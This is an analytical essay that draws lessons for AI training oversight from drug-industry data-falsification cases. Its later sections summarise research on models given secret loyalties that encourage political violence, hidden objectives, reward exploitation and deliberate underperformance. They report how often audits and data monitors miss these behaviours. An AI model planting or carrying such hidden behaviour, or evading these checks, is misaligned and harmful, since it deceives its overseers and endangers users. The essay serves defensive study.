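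The head of quality and three former supervisors pleaded guilty on 8 March 2007, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. A quality control manager pleaded guilty in April, and Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reported a sixth plea in August. The defendants described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". McDowall writes that the head of quality went to prison for 18 months. SEC's *Complaint* (2007) alleges that he made $909,000 by selling Able shares while he knew about the falsification. The quality control manager received two years' probation and a $3,000 fine, according to FDA's *Dilip Patel; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2018).

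According to the charges against that manager in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, he supervised the falsification of test results for the heart drug in 2003 on someone else's instructions. In late 2004, on instructions from the head of quality, he told a chemist to falsify results for an attention-deficit drug.

Able's audit trail was complete and hard to tamper with. The fraud went undetected only because everyone responsible for reading the trail was either involved or checking other things. As with Kaketsuken's false records, a lone researcher would struggle to arrange that, unless the company leaves the log review to the researcher's own team.

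### AveXis and the mouse test

AveXis, which the Swiss drug maker Novartis bought in 2018, makes Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. Without treatment, more than 90 percent of infants with the most common and severe form of this inherited disease die or need permanent ventilation by age two.

From about March 2017 to June 2018, AveXis measured the strength of each lot in mice with a similar mutation. AveXis (2019), the company's written reply to the FDA, explains the method. Without treatment, these mice die about 15 days after birth. Staff recorded each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage, copied it onto a data sheet and calculated the median survival of each group. They compared the new lot with a reference lot to get the new lot's relative potency.

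A single altered date can change a median. If five mice live for 14, 16, 17, 21 and 24 days, the median is 17. If somebody changes the 17 to 22, the median becomes 21.

AveXis used the mouse test to compare the first lot, which a hospital had made, with lots from its own improved process, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis*. A company that changes its process partway through development needs such a comparison to argue that results from patients who received the old version also apply to the new one. *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019) reports that the FDA, in a memo, called the test "critical" to the comparison.

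An employee alleged that two senior executives, both founders of the company, had altered some of the data or told others to. AveXis concluded that they had either manipulated data or pressured laboratory staff to do so. Both executives denied it, and no court is known to have ruled on the allegation. The dates below come from AveXis's reply and from the FDA's statement and inspection report.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
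|---|---|
| 14 March | AveXis's senior management learns of the allegation |
| 28 March | AveXis informs Novartis |
| 3 May | AveXis places the two executives on leave |
| 15 May | AveXis opens a formal quality report |
| 24 May | The FDA approves Zolgensma |
| 28 June | AveXis tells the FDA |
| 6 August | The FDA makes the matter public |
| 13 August | AveXis dismisses the two executives |

### Why AveXis waited

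AveXis learned of the allegation 71 days before the approval and told the FDA 35 days after the approval. The company said it had first needed to find out whether the allegation was true. Investigators spent more than 2,000 hours comparing handwritten and electronic records, and some discrepancies had innocent causes. AveXis at first kept the matter out of its formal quality system, because both executives had access to that system and would have learned of the investigation.

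The secrecy seems reasonable, given how much the accused intern at ByteDance could learn from his team's meetings. But the need for it largely ended three weeks before the approval, on 3 May, when the executives lost access to data, systems and staff. The inspection report, FDA (2019), cites AveXis for not documenting why it waited until 15 May to open a quality report.

Mezher reports that Novartis's chief executive denied timing the disclosure around the approval. Whatever the reason, the company had a lot to gain by waiting. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a senior FDA official wrote that the agency would have approved the therapy eventually, but would have missed its target date of 31 May if it had known about the manipulation sooner. Approving it later would also have been bad for infants waiting for treatment, but the FDA should have been the one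 to weigh that against the doubts about the data. AveXis has since promised to report any credible allegation about data in a submitted application within five business days.

The product appears to have been sound. The FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* said the concerns affected only a small portion of the product testing data, the human trials still supported a favourable balance of benefit and risk, and Zolgensma should stay on the market. An internal memo was slightly more cautious, saying the manipulation probably affected the interpretation of the first clinical trial but apparently not of the later Phase 3 results (RAPS). AveXis said correcting the data did not turn any passing result into a failing one. The FDA closed the case without penalties.

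AveXis had an earlier chance to investigate its mouse data in August 2018, about five weeks before it applied for approval, when staff noticed that some recorded survival times for one lot were wrong. Most were off by one day, which the company blamed on unclear instructions. Four were off by between 2 and 19 days, and FDA inspectors found no record that anyone had investigated those further. The largest error was longer than an untreated mouse usually lives. The larger errors may have been copying mistakes, and this lot was not one of the four lots at the centre of the later inquiry. But the many harmless one-day errors probably made the larger ones easier to dismiss.

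### What an audit trail can prove and what it misses

An audit trail can't establish a motive, but a long run of failing test results that someone changed to passing without explanation is hard to attribute to carelessness.

The trail records only what happens inside the system, though. Able's software could log that the instrument had tested a vial and what weight an analyst had typed, but not which tablet the liquid came from or what the powder actually weighed. At AveXis, much of the evidence never entered a system with an audit trail. Staff wrote mouse weights in a logbook by hand, although the balance could print them, and a quality employee had accepted some raw data by word of mouth. Investigators could find the discrepancies by comparing the cage cards with the data sheets because staff had recorded each death on both.

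Shared logins are another gap. If five analysts use one account, the log only narrows the search to five people, and each can blame the others. Administrator rights are worse, as the ByteDance case suggested, because they can include control over the log itself. McDowall cites FDA warning letters from March and April 2025 to International Laboratories Corporation and Mentha & Allied Products. The violations included analysts being able to delete records, manipulate data and "time travel", which presumably means resetting the computer's clock so that a test appears to have run on another day.

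Paper records can be destroyed. In 2022, FDA inspectors at a plant owned by the Indian drug maker Intas found bags of torn-up quality records and learned that an employee had poured acid over printouts from laboratory balances. Inspectors could have checked those printouts against the weights that analysts typed into the computer. An inspector may be able to prove that someone destroyed an original record without ever learning what was on it.

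### Why regulators want routine review

Part 211 requires a second person to review laboratory records for accuracy and completeness. It does not mention audit trails, but McDowall writes that since the Able case the FDA has read this requirement as covering electronic originals and the relevant audit-trail entries. The agency also rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections, and the new version, which took effect in 2012, made a data integrity audit one of three objectives.

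In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA asks companies to review an audit trail as often as the rules require them to review the data it covers. For batch data, that means before the batch is released. If the rules set no frequency, the company should choose one based on how important the data are and what other controls protect them. The FDA also recommends giving administrator rights to people who are not responsible for the records' content.

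Companies need to choose which log entries people review, because most entries in a busy laboratory record ordinary work. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of them will soon stop reading and sign anyway, like the workers at Kobayashi Kako who signed for checks nobody had done. A better approach is to have software pick out the entries that matter, such as a pass that follows a failure on the same sample, a changed weight or a deleted file. At Able, reviewers could have started with a list of samples that had more than one result.

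People who falsify data adapt to this. McDowall describes analysts who run one or two samples to see the results and then abandon the test, or who blame an instrument fault and start again. A reviewer therefore needs to see unfinished tests as well as finished ones, and to compare each claimed fault with the instrument's log.

Regulators want this review to be routine because the alternative is to wait for a tip. Tips exposed Kaketsuken, Able, AveXis and Cetero Research, a Texas laboratory. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that an FDA agent had visited Cetero many times over a decade before a former employee's allegation led to an investigation in 2010. These cases may exaggerate how often routine checks fail, because a falsification that a reviewer catches in its first week rarely makes the news, but the falsification at Able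 went on for about six years.

### False evaluation results for a training change

Suppose a researcher wants to add a dataset to a model's post-training, and the company requires evidence that the new model still refuses dangerous requests. The researcher evaluates the model before and after the change and attaches the scores to the request. The reviewer may examine the dataset carefully but accept the scores without questioning them. The table compares what people did at Able and AveXis with what a researcher might do, and lists a record that could expose each action.

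| At the drug company | In a model evaluation | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed test until it passes | Repeating an evaluation and reporting the best score | A count of all runs, including abandoned ones |
| Changing how the software measures a peak | Changing how a program scores the answers | A comparison of the scoring code and settings with the approved version |
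| Swapping the vial | Testing a different checkpoint from the one in the request | A hash of the checkpoint, taken by the evaluation system |
| Altering a figure on a data sheet | Altering a score in the summary | The model's stored answers, which a reviewer can score again |
| Leaving failures out of an application | Leaving out an evaluation that went badly | A list of required evaluations, fixed in advance |

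Repetition may be the most tempting of these, because it hardly feels like cheating. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so scores vary. If a model has a 10 percent chance of passing an evaluation by luck, a researcher who runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^10). The passing score would be real and the stored answers would support it, so a reviewer could detect the problem only by noticing that the other nine or so runs were missing.

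Able had a sensible rule for retesting but ignored it. The laboratory had to write down beforehand how many retests it would do, and either a second chemist had to do at least 60 percent of them or two new chemists had to do them all. An AI company could likewise fix the number of runs in advance and have someone other than the researcher start most of them.

Researchers also repeat evaluations for good reasons, such as a crash or a bug in the scoring program. A reviewer can't treat every repeat as suspicious, any more than AveXis could treat every one-day error as fraud. But the researcher can write down the reason for discarding a run at the time, and the reviewer can look for a crash report that matches it.

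These records are useful only if researchers must use the company's evaluation system. Someone who runs the tests on another machine and types the scores into a form leaves no more of an audit trail than AveXis's staff did with their logbook. The company should accept only scores that its system produced, and nobody whose changes the system evaluates should have administrator rights over it.

A false result can also weaken later checks, as when Able's led the FDA to drop the mixing test. A researcher might use a string of good scores to argue that an evaluation wastes computing time. Any request to drop an evaluation therefore deserves closer review than an ordinary change, including a review of every past run.

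An AI company can also check a result without an audit trail, by repeating the test. The FDA's inspectors did something similar at Able with tablets the company had kept from a 2001 batch. The batch's master record gave the wrong thickness range, which somebody had corrected by hand. One data sheet listed thicknesses for 60 tablets, all within the wrong range, but when the stored tablets were measured in 2005, they fitted the correct one. The figures on the sheet were evidently not real measurements.

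AveXis could not have done the same with three of its four disputed lots, because they had expired or been used up. A stored checkpoint doesn't expire, so someone outside the researcher's team could rerun a random selection of evaluations each month without telling the researcher in advance which ones.

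## Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan, 2018: a recorded change whose danger was missed

In 2011 Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, adopted a cheaper way to make valsartan, the active ingredient in a common blood-pressure tablet. The company had recorded and approved the change. Change control relies on approvers to work out what a change will do, but Huahai's did not foresee that the new process would also produce N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. The contamination led to a worldwide recall in 2018.

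### A cheaper way to make valsartan

Huahai approved the new process in November 2011. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the company aimed to improve the process, increase yield and lower costs. The change involved a new solvent, whose name the FDA redacted. The chemistry in EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), a review of valsartan and four related drugs, suggests the solvent was dimethylformamide (DMF), which is common in industry.

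NDMA formed in four steps:

1. Valsartan's molecule contains a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom, which chemists build using sodium azide.
2. Some azide is left over. It is toxic, so Huahai destroyed it with sodium nitrite, which turns into nitrous acid in acidic conditions.
3. DMF can break down when heated and release dimethylamine. It may also contain some dimethylamine from the start.
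4. Dimethylamine reacts with nitrous acid to form NDMA.

The solvent and the nitrite each had a legitimate purpose, so an assessor who considered them one at a time might not have objected. The danger came from combining them. The EMA later recommended, among other things, separating the liquid layers before destroying the azide.

### A peak that the laboratory took for noise

Huahai's own test results included a possible sign of NDMA from the beginning. Its laboratory checked valsartan for leftover solvents by chromatography, the method that Able's chemists abused. Charts from the 2012 validation batches, made to show that the new process worked, had at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would probably appear. Staff told FDA inspectors in 2018 that they had known of a peak there but had considered it noise and hadn't investigated further.

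Huahai had also failed to follow up on other unexplained results. Two batches of half-finished valsartan failed a limit for an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but never did. It reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

The FDA also came close to finding the problem. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reports that inspectors listed problems at Huahai in November 2016 and May 2017. The May 2017 list included a failure to properly investigate unidentified impurities. But FDA's *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation* explains that the criticism concerned tests that would not normally detect nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA.

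On 6 June 2018 a customer complained about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. *'Please pay attention'* (Edney, 2022), a Bloomberg article about the lawsuits that followed, identifies the customer as Novartis, which had developed the original brand of valsartan. Novartis seems to have used the same general kind of test as Huahai, and it found the NDMA because somebody asked what the peak was.

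Huahai's investigation then stopped too early. The company concluded that only the process with the new solvent was affected, but the FDA found NDMA in several batches from a process that didn't use that solvent. Huahai had not considered whether reused solvents, shared production lines or blended batches might have spread the NDMA. More than two months after the NDMA discovery, the company reported a related carcinogen, NDEA, in valsartan it had made between 2011 and 2015. A well-documented change is an obvious place for investigators to look, and Huahai's investigators apparently didn't look much further.

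Because the change was recorded, regulators still knew roughly when the new process began and could date patients' exposure to between July 2012 and July 2018. At Kaketsuken, where the official records were false, regulators had to reconstruct such dates from other evidence.

### The recalls and the cancer risk

The first recalls came in July 2018, six years and eight months after Huahai approved the change. In the United States, the recalls covered valsartan sold by Major, Solco and Teva, according to RAPS. In Germany, recalls of valsartan from two Chinese manufacturers affected about 40 percent of the patients taking it (*Hypertension trials update*). Companies later recalled two related drugs, losartan and irbesartan, from at least ten manufacturers, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021).

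The EMA estimated the cancer risk from studies in rats. About half of rats given 0.096 mg of NDMA per kilogram of body weight every day develop tumours. The EMA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so a dose 50,000 times smaller would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people. For a 50 kg person, that dose is 96 nanograms a day for 70 years, or about 2,450 micrograms in total.

The EMA then considered a patient who took the highest dose of valsartan every day for six years, using the tablets with the highest average contamination. This patient would have swallowed 24.1 micrograms of NDMA a day, or about 52,800 in total. That is 21.5 times the amount estimated to carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, so the patient's estimated cancer risk is 21.5 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 5,000. Adding four years of exposure to NDEA raises it to 29.5 in 100,000. For comparison, about half of German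 men and a slightly smaller share of German women get cancer at some point in their lives.

The FDA similarly estimated one extra cancer among 8,000 people who took the highest dose for four years, and said the actual risk was probably much lower (Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA announces commitment to resolve safety issue with ARB medications*). Few patients took the affected tablets for that long. A study summarized by CIHR, Canada's health research agency, identified millions of exposures to recalled valsartan in the United States, lasting under six months on average. By the EMA's method, 178 days at the highest dose gives a risk of about 1 in 57,000. But some people took the tablets for years, and *Exposure to Valsartan Products Containing Nitrosamine Impurities* cautions that their risk could be different.

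Researchers have since checked whether patients who took the contaminated valsartan developed cancer more often. A German study of 780,871 patients, *N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Valsartan and the Risk of Cancer* (2021), found no link with cancer overall but a 16 percent higher rate of liver cancer among exposed patients. A French study of 1.4 million patients, *N‐nitrosodimethylamine‐Contaminated Valsartan and Risk of Cancer* (2022), also found no overall increase, but exposed patients had a 12 percent higher rate of liver cancer and a 10 percent higher rate of melanoma.

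The liver results deserve some weight, because data from two countries agree and NDMA causes liver tumours in rats. The increase is also larger than the EMA's estimate suggests. The French researchers calculated 3.7 extra liver cancers a year per 100,000 people, or about 22 over six years, which is as many cancers as the EMA expected over a lifetime in the most heavily exposed patients. Either the exposed patients differed in some other way that the researchers could not adjust for, or the EMA's method was less cautious than it seemed. Both studies also covered too few years to reveal much about cancers that develop slowly.

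### Whether Huahai should have foreseen it

The FDA faulted Huahai for approving the change without properly assessing whether it could create impurities that damage DNA. The company had not considered what the solvent might break down into, or whether the change called for new tests. Huahai replied that its development study was adequate and that predicting NDMA "required an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA disagreed and added that common industry practice may fall short of GMP.

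European inspectors also criticised the company. Italy's medicines agency said in a statement quoted by RAPS that Huahai's risk assessment for the new process was "not satisfactory" and that the company had seen no need to control the new risks. FDA inspectors found that Huahai did not always formally assess the risks of critical changes, according to another RAPS report.

Huahai had a reasonable defence, though. In August 2018 the FDA said that regulators and industry had not fully understood how NDMA could form in this way (American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*). Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that the warning letter contradicted the agency's leaders. An FDA spokeswoman later told Edney that manufacturers at the time would not have been expected to test for NDMA. Other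 companies had missed nitrosamines too, and by the end of January 2019 European authorities had suspended the valsartan certificates of seven manufacturers, including Huahai. The FDA replied that Huahai's valsartan contained significantly more NDMA than other firms'.

The general chemistry was already known. The EMA's report cites a 1967 paper on how nitrous acid reacts with a related group of amines. A chemist who listed everything in the mixture, including what the solvent could break down into, might well have spotted the problem in 2011. But chemists at several companies apparently didn't think to make such a list.

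Huahai had less excuse by July 2017, when Jinsheng Lin, a scientist in one of its quality units, emailed a supervisor and other managers. Lin was studying a proposed new way to make irbesartan, and compared an impurity from that process to the NDMA "that occurs in valsartan when quenched with sodium nitrite" (quenching is the step that destroys leftover azide). Lin also mentioned another company's 2013 patent, which recommended an alternative to sodium nitrite, and ended, "So leaders please pay attention to this issue."

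A lawyer for Huahai told Edney that the company could not have known from the email alone that its valsartan process would form a carcinogen, and that the email was hard to translate. This defense is difficult to accept because Lin named both the chemical and the step that produced it. The email suggests that Huahai had no reliable way to reopen an old approval when one of its own scientists found a problem, though it doesn't prove that anyone foresaw the danger in 2011.

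### What regulators changed

The FDA blocked imports from the factory in September 2018 and lifted the ban in 2021. It also published methods for detecting nitrosamines in this class of drugs.

In Europe, the EMA set temporary limits and gave manufacturers two years to review their processes. The NDMA limit for valsartan was 0.3 parts per million (ppm), which the EMA planned to tighten to 0.03 ppm after the two years. Huahai's batches had averaged about 60 ppm. The EMA also told manufacturers to control recycled solvents and, where possible, to avoid the conditions that produce nitrosamines, for example by replacing the solvent or the nitrite.

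These measures made nitrosamines a known contaminant, and people soon found them in other drugs. Edney lists the stomach medicine Zantac, some versions of the diabetes drug metformin, muscle relaxants and smoking-cessation drugs. But a nitrosamine test does not detect other unexpected impurities.

Two of the FDA's responses were more general. Its commissioner said that the agency wanted ingredient makers to report more of their process changes so that regulators could evaluate them (BioPharma Dive). That would add a reviewer, but in this case the regulators understood the chemistry no better than the company did. The FDA also required Huahai to write procedures for comparing the impurities in its products with earlier results, to detect differences caused by changes in materials, equipment or process. A laboratory can notice a new impurity this way before anyone has identified it.

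### Why routine tests look only for known faults

Before a routine test can be run, somebody has to decide what to measure and how much is too much. Laboratories set general limits for impurities that nobody has specified, but these have to be loose. The EMA mentions one manufacturer that applied a general limit of 1,000 ppm to a different valsartan impurity, which does not damage DNA. Huahai's worst batch contained 240 ppm of NDMA, which would have been well within that limit but was 800 times what the EMA later allowed.

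A larger sample would not have helped, as with any fault that a test's designers never thought of. Even the cleanest batch in Huahai's figures contained some NDMA, so a laboratory with the right test could have found the problem in almost any sample.

Evaluations of AI models have the same limitation. A company might check whether a new version still refuses dangerous requests, solves mathematics problems and avoids insulting people. Each evaluation tests for a failure that somebody thought of, so a change that makes the model worse in some other way can leave every score unchanged. An overall average has the same weakness as the 1,000 ppm limit, because a rare but serious fault barely changes it.

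### A truthful form and an unexpected effect

Suppose a researcher proposes adding 5,000 tutoring conversations to a model's post-training, to make it more encouraging. The request is accurate, and a reviewer who reads a sample finds patient teachers helping students. The company already uses a reward signal that favours answers users like. The conversations and the reward each look harmless alone, as the solvent and the nitrite did, but together they teach the model to praise people whether or not they are right, including people who have misdiagnosed their own chest pain.

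Reward changes are probably harder to judge than datasets, because the reviewer may have only a few lines of scoring code to read. Those lines describe what the company will reward, and the reviewer has to guess what else a model might do to earn that reward.

The reviewer in this example has followed every rule. An audit trail would show that the right person added the right files, and a batch-record review would show that the run matched the plan. A better risk assessment would begin by listing the data, rewards and earlier training that the new material will interact with. The reviewer and researcher could then write down what they expect to change and what they expect to stay the same, and choose tests for both. People who work on the other parts of training should contribute, since the researcher who proposes a dataset may know little about the rewards.

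A company could also copy the comparison that the FDA asked Huahai to make. It could give the old and new models the same few thousand ordinary prompts, without deciding in advance what counts as a failure, and have somebody explain the differences. If a side effect appears on one prompt in a thousand, 5,000 prompts will produce five examples on average. Noticing them is harder, because two versions of a model will word most of their answers differently, and a tired reviewer may dismiss the odd ones as noise, as Huahai's laboratory did with its peak. Software could group similar differences so that the reviewer has fewer to read.

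### A complete form and a misleading reason

A researcher could also declare a change and lie about its purpose. Suppose someone wants a model to favour a particular company, submits a dataset that will have this effect, and describes it as "better product advice". The form lists every file, the hashes match and two people sign. Strictly speaking, this is not an undisclosed change, because the researcher recorded it, got it approved and hid only its purpose.

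The false reason can misdirect the whole review, because reviewers use the stated purpose to decide which specialists to consult and which tests to run. For a dataset about product advice, they would probably check whether the advice is accurate and helpful, and it might be both. They would have no reason to check whether one company's products come up too often. Similarly, the assessors at the tablet plant asked about heat and moisture because the supervisor had said the granules were too damp.

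Proving that the researcher lied is also hard. Bypassing approval breaks a rule whatever the motive, but a researcher who gave a false reason for a change can say that its effect was a surprise, just as an honest colleague would. Investigators would need other evidence, such as private messages, payments, or earlier experiments in which the researcher had already seen the effect. Logs of research runs could reveal those experiments, which is another reason to keep them.

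To reduce this risk, a company could have someone other than the researcher choose the tests, based on the files and code rather than the researcher's stated reason for the change. That person would ask what the material could teach a model, including anything unwanted. This question also helps catch honest mistakes, so the company can ask it about every change without accusing anyone. Like black-box audits, this review will still miss some effects, particularly in large datasets or when the effect depends on a rare prompt.

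Some effects will appear only after release, so the company needs a way to act on late warnings. Novartis's complaint led to a recall within weeks, while Lin's email apparently led to nothing for almost a year. Lin was working on a different drug, and the AI equivalent might be a researcher who finds a side effect of a shared dataset while training an unrelated model. Somebody would then have to look up every earlier run that used the dataset and decide whether to reopen its approval.

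## Testing altered models, 2025 and 2026: what audits and data checks find

A company would need fewer records of how it trained a model if tests of the finished model could reveal any undisclosed change. Huahai's laboratory could have found NDMA in almost any batch once it knew what to look for, and perhaps auditors could likewise find hidden behaviour in a model. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have deliberately altered models and measured how often auditors, some of them people and others AI agents, noticed.

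### A loyalty that the audits missed

In the most relevant experiment, from May 2026, Lamerton and Roger gave three language models a secret loyalty to one unnamed politician (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so even the largest was small by current standards.

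Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of 200 test conversations that met these conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the user was not extreme, and at most 1 percent when the user supported someone else. An evaluator asking ordinary questions would therefore have been unlikely to see the loyalty.

The researchers then tried five black-box techniques with fixed prompts, which they call static audits:

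- They asked the model directly about its loyalties.
- They wrote the start of the model's answer and let it finish.
- They did the same with notes that the model might treat as private.
- They had it continue plain text instead of acting as an assistant.
- They let it write both sides of a conversation.

Each technique used ten prompts, run three times each, which gave 150 attempts per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the results for the three main models.

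| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique | Result for all five techniques together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus whom the model favours | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | All of the above | 33% | 5% to 17% |

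At level 3, the auditor knew that the loyalty appeared with extremist users but never identified whom it favoured. Level 5 is hardly an audit, because the auditor already has the answer and is only trying to confirm it.

These samples are small. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and repeating ten prompts is less informative than trying thirty different ones. An auditor who made 10,000 attempts might get some genuine admissions but would have trouble recognising them, because models questioned this way often make up hidden objectives. In the experiment, another model screened the transcripts using an exact description of the loyalty, which a real auditor at level 1 would not have to check admissions against. The researchers found that 35 of the 106 transcripts it flagged were false alarms.

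Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At the first three levels, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the altered models from unaltered ones, and the loyalty never appeared.

### Confirming a suspicion

The audits did better when the researchers already suspected a particular politician. With everything else known, they tested the 7-billion-parameter model for loyalty to the correct politician and to four others. The static audits were positive in 18 percent of attempts for the correct politician and in 4 to 8 percent for the others. Similarly, Kaketsuken's inspectors found the false records only after learning from a letter what to look for.

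An auditor without a tip could test a list of possible beneficiaries and circumstances. Testing 200 beneficiaries in 50 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a fairly short list. A large AI company could perhaps afford it for an important release, but the search would fail if the list omitted the right combination.

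The audits may also have failed partly because the altered models showed the loyalty much less reliably outside the test set. In Petri's conversations at level 5, the three altered models showed it 40, 50 and 40 percent of the time, while the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers 70 percent of the time. Three further models, trained on more diluted data, showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of test conversations. In Petri's conversations at level 5, one of these showed it in 3 of 20 conversations and the other two never did.

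A loyalty this fragile would be less useful to whoever planted it, so the results may overstate the danger. Lamerton and Roger think a better-resourced attacker could produce a more dependable loyalty. Nobody knows whether a more dependable loyalty would also be easier to detect.

### What the data monitor caught and missed

The same researchers also used another AI model as a monitor to check the training data. They drew 100 random transcripts from each of several training mixes, and the monitor rated each transcript from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning). They did not tell the monitor what kind of tampering to look for. Three of the mixes contained different shares of poisoned transcripts, which were intended to teach the loyalty.

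Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned transcripts that the monitor flags. The paper reports precision for transcripts with the top rating, but not how many poisoned transcripts each sample contained, so recall can only be roughly estimated. The estimate uses the expected number of poisoned transcripts in a random sample of 100, which is 12.5 when 12.5 percent of all transcripts are poisoned and proportionally lower when the share is lower.

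| Poisoned share of the mix | Expected poisoned transcripts in 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 40% |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3.125 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 32% |

At the highest share, most of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned transcripts. High precision means that a flagged transcript deserves attention, but it doesn't show whether the transcripts the monitor passed are clean.

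The counts are tiny, and one more false alarm in the last row would have cut precision from 33 to 25 percent. Still, there is a simple reason for precision to fall as poison gets rarer. The monitor raised two false alarms in every sample, or about 2 percent of the harmless transcripts. If it catches a share r of the poisoned items and wrongly flags a share a of the harmless ones, and a fraction f of all items is poisoned, then

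precision = r × f / (r × f + a × (1 − f)).

If the monitor flags 40 percent of poisoned examples (r) and 2 percent of harmless ones (a), then in a post-training dataset of 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 100 poisoned examples and 2,000 harmless ones. Only 5 percent of the flagged examples would be poisoned, but a few people could read all 2,100 in a week or two. In a billion web documents with 250 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 20 million harmless ones, which is too many to read. Such data checks are therefore much more practical for post-training, where an insider also has the most influence.

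A monitor with low recall is more useful for discovering that somebody tampered with a dataset than for cleaning it. If the monitor has a 40 percent chance of catching each poisoned example, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 250, and one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation. But deleting only the flagged examples would leave about 150 in place. The monitor might also miss every poisoned example for the same reason, in which case having more of them would not make detection more likely.

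The monitor's task was fairly easy, because conversations in which an assistant encourages political violence are obviously alarming. It would have had less reason to flag a dataset that subtly favours one company's products. In other experiments, inspection has missed some poisoned data. However, the monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with a two-sentence instruction. A current model with a more specific instruction would probably catch more.

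### Auditors with more access

In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine a model's weights and internal calculations. Anthropic tested the value of this access in 2025 by asking four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded and that access to the training data and the model's internals mattered. Lamerton and Roger add that tools for examining the internals could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

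That result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. Another game that year, which used models from the UK's AI Security Institute, included normal models as well. The auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that they classified one of the five correctly.

A game with human players is hard to repeat because they learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 altered models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. One such behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses about a model was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised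 this to 58 percent. White-box tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded with 51 percent of the easiest group of models and 22 percent of the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor facing a real undisclosed change would not know which group the model resembled.

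The 58 percent figure probably overstates the tools' usefulness in one way. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean model, and ten guesses per model would give investigators many false leads to check. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and current models are far better at long investigations like this. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For example, one tool's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

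A newer approach trains a small add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with one of these, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best white-box tool. The lead may be very small, since Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58 percent for their best tool.

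The add-on did well on some models unlike any it had trained on. It identified the hidden behaviour at least once in seven of nine models covertly trained to answer disguised harmful requests. It also reported deliberate underperformance in 33 percent of answers from the models in the UK game, compared with 16 percent from models with other hidden behaviours. This difference would justify a closer look but would not be enough to prove an accusation.

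The add-ons can also lose accuracy on models that had a different kind of training from those they learned on. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found this problem in an earlier version. The paper's improved training method raised the rate of correct descriptions on the 56-model set by 4.7 percentage points.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors who have the model from before the suspected change can compare it with the later version, much as Huahai had to compare new batches with old ones.

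Kocher and colleagues give the older and newer versions of a model the same ordinary text and compare the scores they assign to every possible next word. Words that the newer version consistently scores higher can reveal what it was trained on, even when the text is about something else. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking might score "cake" slightly higher in an article about tax. In a model with many planted biases, a single comparison found words related to about a third of them. The method needs the models' output scores but not their weights.

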